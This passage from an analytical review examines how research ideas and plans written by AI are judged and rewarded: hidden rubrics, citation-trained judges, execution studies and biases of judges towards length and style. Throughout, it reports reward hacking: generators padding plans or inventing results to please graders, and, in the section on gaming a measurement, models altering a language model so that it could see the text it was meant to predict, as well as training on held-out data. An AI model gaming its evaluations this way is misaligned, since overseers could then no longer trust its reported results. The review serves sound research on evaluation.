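By step 100, however, the plans had already begun to get worse on one criterion, efficiency in cost and effort. Qwen's scores for it rose during training while Claude's fell, and the experts agreed with Claude, preferring the untrained model's plans on feasibility nearly two thirds of the time. The 750-word cap could not prevent this because it left plenty of room for unnecessary experiments.

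Claude's scores were also a doubtful warning sign. When Goel and colleagues asked it which plan was better overall, it agreed with the majority of the experts only 50% of the time. When it marked individual rubric items in the trained model's plans, it agreed with them 44% of the time, mostly because it was much stricter. Step 120 is therefore only the point at which two models began to disagree. Experts did not judge the later plans, so they might have stopped seeing improvement before or after that step.

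Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that, while they could use a stronger model to check a weaker one, a company training the strongest model in existence could not. They say that human experts would have to do the checking in that case. The method would still save a great deal of expert time, since experts would be needed only at intervals instead of for every plan.

Goel and colleagues also trained without a common safeguard, a penalty on the generator for drifting too far from the original model. In tests on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter generator, removing the penalty raised the share of rubric items that Claude judged satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%. They read through the resulting plans and noticed no gaming. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers can easily mistake superfluous detail for thoroughness.

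### Fields that no expert checked

In medicine and the eight preprint subjects, all the evidence comes from models. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the plans against their rubrics, and training improved the scores in these fields too. But Goel and colleagues also asked the same three models to choose the better plan, with instructions like those given to the experts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained model's plan.

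| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude preferred the untrained plans about 70% of the time outside machine learning. It may be wrong, since it was also lukewarm about the machine learning plans that experts liked. GPT-5 matched the experts best on the machine learning plans, agreeing with their majority on 75.3% of goals, and it favoured the trained model in all three fields. But on the preprints the panel preferred the trained model only slightly, giving it an average rating of 6.92 against 6.83 for the untrained one. The 70% result from machine learning may not hold for medicine.

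Training carried over between fields. The generator trained on medical goals improved its rubric score on machine learning goals by 15%, and it did better on the preprint goals than the generator trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes a research plan good in general. This could be true, because controls, confounders and clear comparisons matter in every field. But a way of writing that pleases graders would also carry over from medicine to physics, and we can't tell from rubric scores which of the two the models learned.

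### How much a hidden rubric protects

Hiding the rubric is meant to stop the generator from tailoring its output to the scoring criteria. The generator could hardly have predicted that a plan for improving tool documentation would earn credit for exploring diverse uses, except by working out that the plan needs it. If a published rule required every good question to mention a threshold, the generator could comply without reasoning about the topic.

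The protection is incomplete because the goal reveals part of the rubric. In the documentation example, the goal requires the framework to be fully automated and to scale to many tools, and the rubric has one item for automation and another for scale. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model check how often this happens. It judged that 31.29% of the rubric items in the machine learning collection and 34.10% in the preprint collection could be inferred from the goal alone. They warn that a generator can earn credit for these items by paraphrasing the goal.

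That is a little harsh on the original design, because a judge should check that a plan respects the stated constraints, and the grader is supposed to reject an item if the plan claims to handle it without saying how. Still, by these figures, only about two thirds of each rubric is information that the generator lacks.

In PaperGym, Wang and colleagues reduced the overlap by writing each question from a paper's aims and background, and its reference answer from the methods and experiments. In their collection of 20,000 exercises, the share of rubric items that could be inferred from the question fell to 3.73%. In three-way contests judged by models, a small model produced the winning plan 58.1% of the time after training on this collection, 28.2% after training on a rival collection, and 13.7% without training on either. The rival collection was not the one that Goel and colleagues built,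 and it differs from PaperGym's in more than leakage. PaperGym shows that designers can hide a rubric more thoroughly, but it doesn't show whether experts would notice any difference in the plans.

A second weakness is that, even if nothing leaked, the generator could learn to exploit the seven guidelines, because they are the same for all of the thousands of goals it trains on. It can learn that graders reward specific detail without knowing any item on the hidden list. The superfluous detail in the later plans fits this explanation, since specific detail helps satisfy a guideline that applies to every goal. Hiding the rubric therefore does much less to prevent gaming of the guidelines than of the goal-specific items.

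Goel and colleagues did show that the specific rubric items matter. When they trained the smaller generator using the general guidelines alone, it satisfied 20.9% of items by Claude's marking, compared with 29.7% when the grader also had the specific rubric. This comparison favours the full method because Claude was also marking against specific rubrics, so they asked model judges simply which plan they preferred. The judges chose the plan from the full method 63.4% of the time, but only 16.2% of the time on feasibility. The hidden items seem to have made plans both more complete and more elaborate.

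Another of their results suggests that a rubric score reflects how fully a plan is written up, as well as how good the plan is. The reference solutions, which describe what the papers' authors did, satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items. The small trained generator scored higher without seeing the papers, but its plans weren't better than the authors' research. Llama 4 Maverick had left important details out of the reference solutions when it summarized the papers, and the grader gives no credit for good research described vaguely.

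### Why a plan is easier to mark than a question

Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals, so their generator never has to choose what is worth studying. Every goal comes from a published paper whose authors had already decided it was worth pursuing, and the machine learning goals had also passed peer review. The experts' 70% preference therefore concerns plans for problems that someone else chose.

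The method would be hard to extend to problem formulation. A list of required features makes sense for plans because a goal limits what counts as a good one, and two competent plans for improving tool documentation will share many features. But the same background papers can support many good questions. A rubric based on the question the real authors pursued would reward the generator for guessing that question and penalize all the other good ones.

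General criteria, such as whether a question addresses a gap or would interest people outside the subfield, are the same for every question, so a system trained against them would soon learn what they are. A judge that relied on them would be in much the same position as the judges in RQ-Bench. It needs a different kind of information to judge what is worth studying.

### Learning from citations

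Citations are one possible source of information for the judge. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, measured by the total citations a paper can be expected to receive over time. They argue that citations reflect the judgment of a whole research community, and are cheaper to collect and less idiosyncratic than the opinions of a few hired experts.

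They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow subject category and appeared at about the same time, but one had more citations, by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A language model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and predicted which paper had more citations. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

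Tong and colleagues trained judges of several sizes this way. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of them before and after training. To get a pair of papers right, a judge had to pick the right paper twice, the second time with the order reversed, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | What decided the winner | 4-billion-parameter judge | 30-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
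| 1,000 pairs from the training period | Citations | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| 904 pairs from 2025 | Citations | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| 611 submissions pairs from ICLR | Reviewers' scores | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| 599 arXiv pairs | Online attention | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |
| 160 biology preprint pairs | Citations | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |

The training papers all appeared before 2025, so the second row rules out the judge having merely memorised during that training which papers became famous. The third row is more interesting for the optimists because a judge trained only on citations also became better at predicting what peer reviewers liked. This suggests that it learned something broader than citation habits.

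The tests were fairly easy, however. In the first row, the better-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. The conference pairs came from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling such papers apart helps to find the few outstanding items in a large pile, but training a generator requires finer distinctions.

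### Who judged the new ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a citation-trained judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up. It writes eight follow-ups for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. The reward for each idea is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

Judging ideas in pairwise matches avoids scoring each one in isolation, but it also makes overoptimisation harder to see. Each match has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half, even as the generator improves or learns to exploit the judge. Only a comparison with earlier versions or other generators can show that anything has changed.

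The generator was trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, which scored 77.3% on the main test. The often-quoted 82.7% is the score of a larger version of the judge, which was not used in that training.

Tong and colleagues tested the trained and untrained generators on 200 papers from January to July 2025 and 200 from later in the year. Three models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which follow-up idea was better. No human judged any of the ideas. The larger of the two trained generators beat its untrained version in 81.5% of cases on the earlier papers and 83.0% on the later ones.

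The three voters were given the same prompt that the judge had used during training, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count from a pair, rather than a neutral question about quality. Ideas optimized to look citable to one small model therefore also looked citable to three larger ones. This rules out the crudest kind of judge gaming, in which a generator exploits a quirk of a single judge, but not gaming that exploits a weakness all the models share.

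A control experiment makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations and was right only 58.1% of the time on the main test. The generator trained against this judge still beat the untrained generator in 73.0% of cases on the earlier papers and 70.5% on the later ones. Since an even contest would give 50%, the judge without citation training accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained with the citation-trained judge on the earlier papers. Citation training did help, adding 8.5 points there and 12.5 on the later papers, but most of the improvement, as judged by other models, came from optimising against an ordinary model's judgements.

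Tong and colleagues say that their evaluation relies mainly on models and that nobody tested the ideas in experiments. They defend the three-model vote by noting that it picked the better-cited paper 84.4% of the time in their benchmark. This defence works only if skill at comparing published papers carries over to judging ideas that a machine has just written.

### From published papers to machine-written ideas

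There are good reasons to doubt that the benchmark result carries over in full. Published papers by different authors differ widely in quality, and the benchmark keeps only pairs with a clear gap. Eight follow-ups by one generator to one paper probably differ much less in worth, so the judge's errors have more influence, as they do in best-of-N selection. The judge's 77.3% accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence of how often it is right on close ones.

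The generator also invents results, because its instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. One trained generator proposed "MarketFlow", a method for adapting a language model's financial reasoning to live market data. The abstract states that MarketFlow made fewer errors than existing models on a new benchmark, although neither the method nor the benchmark existed. Someone who publishes an abstract reporting a large improvement has usually run an experiment, so training a judge on published papers does little to teach it to discount such claims.

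The untrained generator invents results too, so invention alone can't explain why the trained one wins. But inventing results gives the trained generator an easy way to raise its reward, because it can broaden a claim by adding a few words to the abstract, without doing the extra work that a broader claim requires in a published paper.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested judges on machine-written proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable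 from guessing.

This comparison is limited because the models in TASTE were not trained on citations, and the benchmark measures agreement with researchers in one small field rather than future citations. A specially trained judge might do better. But Fable 5, which is newer than the three models that scored Tong and colleagues' ideas, reached 60% on machine-written proposals, far below the 84.4% that those three reached together on published papers.

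TASTE supports the optimists on one point, that better conditions can improve a judge. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and most models did better with the researchers' rubric than with no guidance. But more information didn't always help. The judges gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

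### Taste or fashion

Even a judge that predicted citations perfectly might teach the generator to favor popular topics. Papers on these topics have more potential readers and more later papers that could cite them, whatever their merits.

The judge's written reasoning relies heavily on popularity. In comparing a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 with a paper on extracting structured information from text, the 30-billion-parameter judge cited the "brand power" of the Gemini report. It picked a paper on training language models over one on formal verification partly because the first addressed a trending and competitive area. Both predictions were correct, and this reasoning is reasonable for predicting citations, but it becomes a problem when the same judge is used to reward new ideas.

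The models that evaluated the ideas gave similar reasons. Gemini 3 Pro favoured MarketFlow partly for its "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 mentioned that it fit current research trends. The losing idea, from the untrained generator, was a system that detects incomplete financial data and requests what is missing. It is hard to say which would make the better project, but trendiness is a poor reason for choosing. Gemini also praised another of the trained generator's ideas for being "better-branded".

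Tong and colleagues tried to measure how much of the judge's skill came from such cues. One test used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair linked to the same computer scientist and drawn from the same subject category and the same three months. Another used 245 pairs that a separate model had confirmed were close in topic. Training still improved both sizes of judge by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than how to recognise famous laboratories and busy fields. The smaller judge, which trained the generator, had gained 19.2 points on the main test, so some of what it learned there may have been to rely on those cues.

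The test on 2025 papers can't settle the matter, because Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old, and a fashion can easily last that long. They recognise that some important papers attract few citations at first. A judge trained on early counts would learn to give low scores to ideas like those.

More importantly, the controlled comparisons test whether the judge can pick the better of two papers on nearly the same topic, but the generator's instructions allow it to leave the original paper's subject and introduce entirely new problems. If moving towards a busier topic wins more matches, training will reward the move, however well the judge compares papers on the same topic.

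## The view that only results show what an idea was worth

Nobody has built MarketFlow, the method whose machine-written abstract reported fewer errors than existing models. People who trust only results think this matters more than which judge reads the abstract or what that judge has learned. Until someone builds and tests an idea, judges can score only the write-up, and a high score means that the write-up makes the idea look promising. Like a model, an expert who rates a proposal's effectiveness at 8 out of 10 is guessing how an experiment will turn out, and a skilful writer can raise that rating without making the idea more effective.

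### Forty-three ideas carried out

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already scored in a 2024 study. The ideas were all about new ways to prompt language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each of the 43 named some preferred topics, received a random idea from those topics without learning its source, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as datasets but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

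The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| Criterion | Human ideas | Model ideas | Extra fall for model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The model ideas started ahead and finished behind on every criterion, and their larger drop in score is statistically significant in all four rows. The human ideas serve as a control, because if reviewers were only harsher on finished papers, both groups should have fallen equally. Overall, the human ideas lost about 0.6 points and the model ideas lost nearly 2.

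Si and colleagues rightly don't claim to have shown that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, the differences after execution could easily be chance. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything but novelty, but this overstates the evidence because one disappointing result lowers all four or five reviews of the same paper. Neither group did well on the overall scale, where 4 means a paper that a major conference would reject and 3 means a clear rejection.

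The early scores also predicted very little about how individual ideas would be rated after the work was done. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for model ideas and 0.16 for human ones. If experts can't tell which human ideas will work out either, the problem goes beyond machine-written prose. But the samples are small, and a measured correlation of −0.09 among 24 ideas is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Only one person carried out each idea, so differences in skill and luck also added noise. The early scores may have had weak predictive value that the study couldn't detect.

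### What the finished papers revealed

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One thought a model-generated idea would be exciting enough to publish if its experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the actual results. For example, one marked down "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

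Reviewers of the finished papers also complained of weak comparisons, missing analyses and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. This supports the case for better-informed judges, because a rubric can include comparisons and costs before anyone runs an experiment. Measured performance was the only thing reviewers noticed late that they could not have known earlier.

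Some of the fall came from ideas that promised studies too expensive to run. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's outputs, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper then listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Researchers made the same substitution for six model ideas and no human ones. Leaving out all six did not change the main finding. Still, a generator can propose an expensive study in one sentence, and a judge who isn't shown what it would cost may reward the idea.

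The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody had the idea before. A finished paper may lack the wording that made a familiar method sound new, as critics of model-written proposals would expect. But reviewers also had to consider whether the idea brought fresh insights, and they may find a method less insightful once they know it failed. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

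Selection may have contributed too. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that the model ideas in the 2024 study came from extensive sampling, while each human contributed one idea. If the filter favoured ideas that read well, we would expect some disappointment, as with the best of sixteen questions.

### Matching ideas to later papers

Checking ideas against other researchers' later papers takes far fewer resources than testing them directly. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 generate ideas from literature published before June 2023 and compared them with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. Two systems each produced 100 ideas. One read an existing paper and retrieved related work before proposing an idea, while the simpler one received only the name of a topic.

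A paper counts as a match if the vectors for its meaning and the idea's have a similarity of at least 0.96. Each matched paper p then receives an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. The term v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none. An idea that matches only an uncited paper at a leading conference therefore scores 0.4, while one that matches only a preprint with half as many citations as the most-cited paper scores 0.3.

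A model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave the two systems almost the same overall score, 7.44 with retrieval and 7.40 without. Their outcome scores differed 2.5-fold, at 0.297 with retrieval and 0.119 without. Among the retrieval system's ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower outcome scores (rank correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that sound novel, and warns that optimising generators to score well with such judges could produce impressive but empty proposals.

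Most of the 2.5-fold gap comes from how often an idea matched anything. At least one match was found for 81% of the retrieval system's ideas and 42% of the simpler system's, a ratio of 1.9. Ideas with a match scored about 0.37 and 0.28 on average, a ratio of 1.3, and multiplying the two ratios gives 2.5. Even the 1.3 may partly reflect the number of matches, because the formula keeps only the best one and the retrieval system's ideas had more of them (9.0 on average, against 3.3).

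Citations add little to the score. The retrieval system's median score was 0.403, of which 0.4 is the credit for a leading conference. In practice, the measure mostly reflects whether an idea resembles some paper at a leading conference, which gives an advantage to a system that starts from a real paper. The gap between the systems also depends on the similarity threshold. It was only 1.1-fold at 0.93 and 3.8-fold at 0.965.

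Llama's knowledge also ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate, so it could already have seen some of the work it was meant to predict. Jiang wrongly treats those six months as a safety margin. One of the showcased successes matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, which the model may have remembered rather than anticipated. Both systems used the same model, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour either one, but it makes the scores a less trustworthy measure of foresight.

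### Why novel ideas fare badly in hindsight

The correlation of −0.29 is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems. An idea unlike anything published scores zero, however good it is. The ideas furthest from a field's past work will often be far from its later work too, so even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation. A fairer test would include only ideas that matched a published paper and check whether the more novel ones matched less important papers.

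The correlation was also significant for only one of the two systems. For the simpler system it was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Jiang acknowledges that all of these results depend on one judge and one model for measuring similarity.

Jiang labels an idea "overhyped" if the judge's overall score was above the median and the outcome score was not. Of the retrieval system's 100 ideas, 26 were overhyped and another 17 scored above the median on both. But 43 ideas had high judge scores and 40 had high outcome scores, so about 17 would have been high on both even if the two scores were unrelated. The judge's overall score therefore looks unrelated to the outcome here, rather than inversely related. Its feasibility ratings did better, correlating at +0.25 with the outcome.

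Jiang accepts that the measure may undervalue revolutionary ideas, and considers this a reasonable tradeoff for measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends. That may be true for a benchmark, but using the measure as a training reward would teach a generator to propose what other people were about to do anyway. *FAME* (2026), a system for forecasting a paper's impact, builds in this conformity by scoring ideas on how well they align with where their field is heading. Citations also reflect the matched paper more than the idea, because the people who earned them chose the experiments and did the work without ever seeing the machine's proposal.

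Someone or something also has to judge whether an idea matches a later paper. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether later machine learning papers had realised a generated idea. The narrowest ideas found a match 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%. A generator rewarded for these matches could raise its score by writing more broadly, which would be gaming the matcher. Jiang describes the opposite problem, in which grand, vague proposals matched nothing, so the wording that scores best depends on the matcher. Human judgements are also unreliable. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, eight annotators judged whether papers matched ideas, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

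### Letting a machine run the experiments

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, avoided both the wait and the matching by automating the coding and running of experiments. A model proposes an idea in ordinary language. A coding model drafts ten sets of changes to an existing program, repairs those that don't fit, and submits the first that does. A scheduler then runs the experiment on free processors, and the system returns the measured result.

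They tried this on two problems: training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and improving a method for teaching a small model mathematics. The generator received earlier ideas with their results, combined the successful ones, and proposed new ones. The table shows the best results from ten rounds of this search.

| Problem | Starting method | Best idea found | Best human result |
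|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, the system narrowly beat the best student on a Stanford graduate course, but on training time it lost badly to the leaders of a public speed contest. The 0.6-point lead in mathematics means little, since it compares the best of 500 ideas with the best of a class.

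Learning from results helped. In a test with GPT-5, the search found better ideas than best-of-N selection from the same number of candidates. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds.

Si and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with the measured results as its reward, and its average reward rose on both problems, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the language model problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalisation layer for another or averaging saved copies of the model. By the end of training, 119 of 128 did. Ideas whose code failed to run earned zero, so a modest change that always ran was safer than an ambitious one.

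The average reward in mathematics rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still below the 48.0% that the starting method achieves with no new idea. Failed runs pull the average down, and much of what the generator learned may have been how to avoid them.

The rewards here were real measurements, so the generator didn't fool anyone. It still got better at something scientists care little about, because they value one breakthrough more than a hundred safe adjustments. A score based on results instead of a judge's opinion may still not measure what people want.

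Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, had more success ten months later. They used AI agents to turn 1,000 AI papers into runnable tasks, each with the paper's method as the standard to beat. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate ideas from recorded research attempts, then used reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas whose results they already knew. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol implemented the small model's ideas for ten papers kept out of training. A score of 0 means matching the paper's method, and 100 is the average gap between that method and a group of leading models, whether they did better or worse. The median score was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning.

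So a generator does not always collapse onto a few safe ideas, and it can learn something from results that carries over to new problems. Training on many tasks instead of one may have helped. But imitation accounted for 43 of the 65 points gained, and the starting score of 41 is suspicious because it means that the typical idea from an untrained small model already beat the published method once GPT-5.6 Sol had implemented it. Either these scaled-down tasks are easy to improve on, or GPT-5.6 Sol supplies much of the quality.

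Ten papers is also a small sample when results vary so much. Lu and colleagues note that a creative, well-implemented idea can fail in a particular setting while a simpler one happens to work. The arithmetic of picking the best of sixteen applies to results as well as to judges' scores, so if results vary more because of luck than because of the ideas' worth, the top result will mostly reflect luck.

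### What a result costs

The 43 projects in the execution study took about 4,400 hours. At the rates that Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid, fees for the researchers and reviewers were roughly $120,000, before computing costs. The reinforcement learning run in mathematics tested 256 ideas in each of 40 rounds, or 10,240 in all. Human researchers working at the pace of the execution study would have needed about a million hours. Automation makes testing at this scale possible only where experiments are short and produce a number, which rules out much of science.

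A judge that could predict results would avoid most of this expense. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, were no better than chance at choosing which of two ideas would perform better. Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of specific changes to how AI models are trained and run. When the model had only descriptions to work from, its rankings correlated with the measured results at 0.51 on average across five settings. When it could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

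This refutes the strict claim that a score given before the work can only rate the write-up. The refutation is limited because the ideas were specific changes to existing programs with a known measure of success, and a research question gives a judge much less to go on. The better predictions also depended on results. The experiments behind the whole collection took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, about 65 hours each. Someone who trusts only results could welcome a judge like this because it learned from what happened and not from anyone's opinion. They would then have little left to disagree about with people who want better-informed judges.

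### Whose skill a result measures

*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that the result of running an idea depends on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. In the automated system of Si and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics problem to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. With GPT-5 as the implementer, a generator would score zero on more than half of them and learn to stop proposing ideas that a better programmer could have made work.

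*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) deals with this by keeping the implementer the same. Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, while the person or model being tested has 40 hours of processor time and decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time. A fixed implementer makes comparisons between proposers fairer, but any idea that Opus 4.8 implements badly will look bad no matter who suggested it. Training on such results would still favour ideas that are easy to program.

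### Gaming a measurement

While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models altered the language model several times to give it access to the text it was supposed to predict. This lowered its measured error without any real improvement. The researchers closed the loophole by making the language model predict one piece of text at a time during the final check.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes tricks that would work on almost any task, such as tampering with the grader, from tricks that exploit how one particular task measures success. Recognising the task-specific kind requires knowing what honest progress on that task looks like. Judging an idea by its results therefore still requires expertise, although the results give the expert more to inspect.

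That extra evidence is an advantage over a proposal. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model audit every submission, including its logs, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. *The Story is Not the Science* applies the same principle to finished papers by having AI agents examine the code and data as well as the text. No comparable check exists for an oversold proposal, because it has no data that could contradict it.

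### Questions without a number to beat

Most of these experiments measured whether a method improved on an existing one, but a research question doesn't have to propose a method. GPT-5.5's question about whether an agent's written thoughts cause its actions has no baseline to beat, and a convincing "no" could be as valuable as a "yes". A project that showed a plausible method to be useless would score badly on the execution study's effectiveness scale, even if it saved other researchers from trying that method.

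*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticises blind peer review as overstretched and inconsistent, and describes a way to assess agents' research without it. An agent investigates the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's work. But the grade is still an expert's judgement, and a person chose the question. To learn whether a machine's own question was worth asking, someone would have to pursue it and then someone would have to judge whether the answer mattered.

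## How length, confidence and fashionable topics affect a judge's score

Researchers test how much wording alone can change a judge's score by rewriting items in a different style, trying to keep the content the same, and having the same judge score both versions. If the content did stay the same and there are enough items to average out random variation in the scores, any consistent difference must come from the style.

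Researchers have mostly run such tests on chat answers and whole papers. A research question is much shorter than either, and its content is harder to hold fixed.

### One question rewritten

The question about how an agent should manage its context is an example. All these versions are invented, and no judge has scored them.

| Version | Wording | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How should an agent manage its context over hundreds of tool calls so that its reasoning does not get worse? | |
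| Padded | Given that an agent adds text to its context with every tool call, and that long tasks can require hundreds of such calls, how should the agent manage this growing context so that its reasoning does not get worse over the course of the task? | Background that a specialist already knows |
| More complete | How should an agent manage its context over hundreds of tool calls so that it solves as large a share of its tasks as it does when ten calls are enough? | A definition of "worse" |
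| More confident | Growing context is the decisive obstacle to long tasks: how must an agent manage its context over hundreds of tool calls so that its reasoning does not get worse? | An unsupported claim about importance |
| More fashionable | How should an autonomous agent orchestrate its agentic memory over long-horizon tool use so that its reasoning does not get worse? | Current vocabulary |

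The padded version has 45 words instead of 20 and asks the same thing. The more complete version is also longer, but it tells the reader what would count as success, so a judge could reasonably give it a higher score. (It is also narrower, which the RQ-Bench experts might hold against it.)

Confidence is harder to separate from content in a question than in a paper. In a paper, an author can replace "suggests" with "shows" without changing the experiment. A question asserts very little, so the easiest way to make it sound confident is to add an assumption. Adding the assumption that growing context is the decisive obstacle changes the question's content as well as its tone, because the question would matter more if the assumption were true.

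The fashionable version mostly renames old things, though "memory" can include notes stored outside the context. Moving the question to a topic that more people work on would go beyond renaming, because it would change the question itself.

### Padding and completeness

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who built a set of chat questions called MT-Bench, reported that model judges tended to favour long answers. This preference was hard to interpret because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs.

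*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated padding from completeness with two sets of paired chat answers. In the first set, of 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length, adding elaboration but no new facts. In the second, of 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A good judge should call the padded pairs ties or lean towards the shorter answer, and should choose the complete answer over the cut one.

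The bias score for padding is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards padding | Net verdicts for the longer answer, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could all recognise missing content, but three also rewarded filler. Soumik interprets Claude's score as a preference for concise answers, but the score comes from a net difference of six verdicts. Chance could easily produce that difference unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

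These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Soumik also found a larger bias toward formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This bias could affect the scores of research plans, which have room for headings, but hardly those of one-sentence questions.

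Evidence from research writing is harder to interpret. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that model reviewers tended to favour longer papers, but longer papers may also report more work. In the same tests, papers cut down to a title, abstract and introduction could receive ratings comparable to those of complete papers, so the reviewers seem to have given credit for what the authors promised.

Length is probably the least worrying of these biases for research questions, because a generator has little room to pad a single sentence. A designer can also impose a word limit, as Goel and colleagues did for research plans.

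### Confidence and hedging

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of confident writing. It used 504 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions to keep the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

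| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average score: original / confident / hedged |
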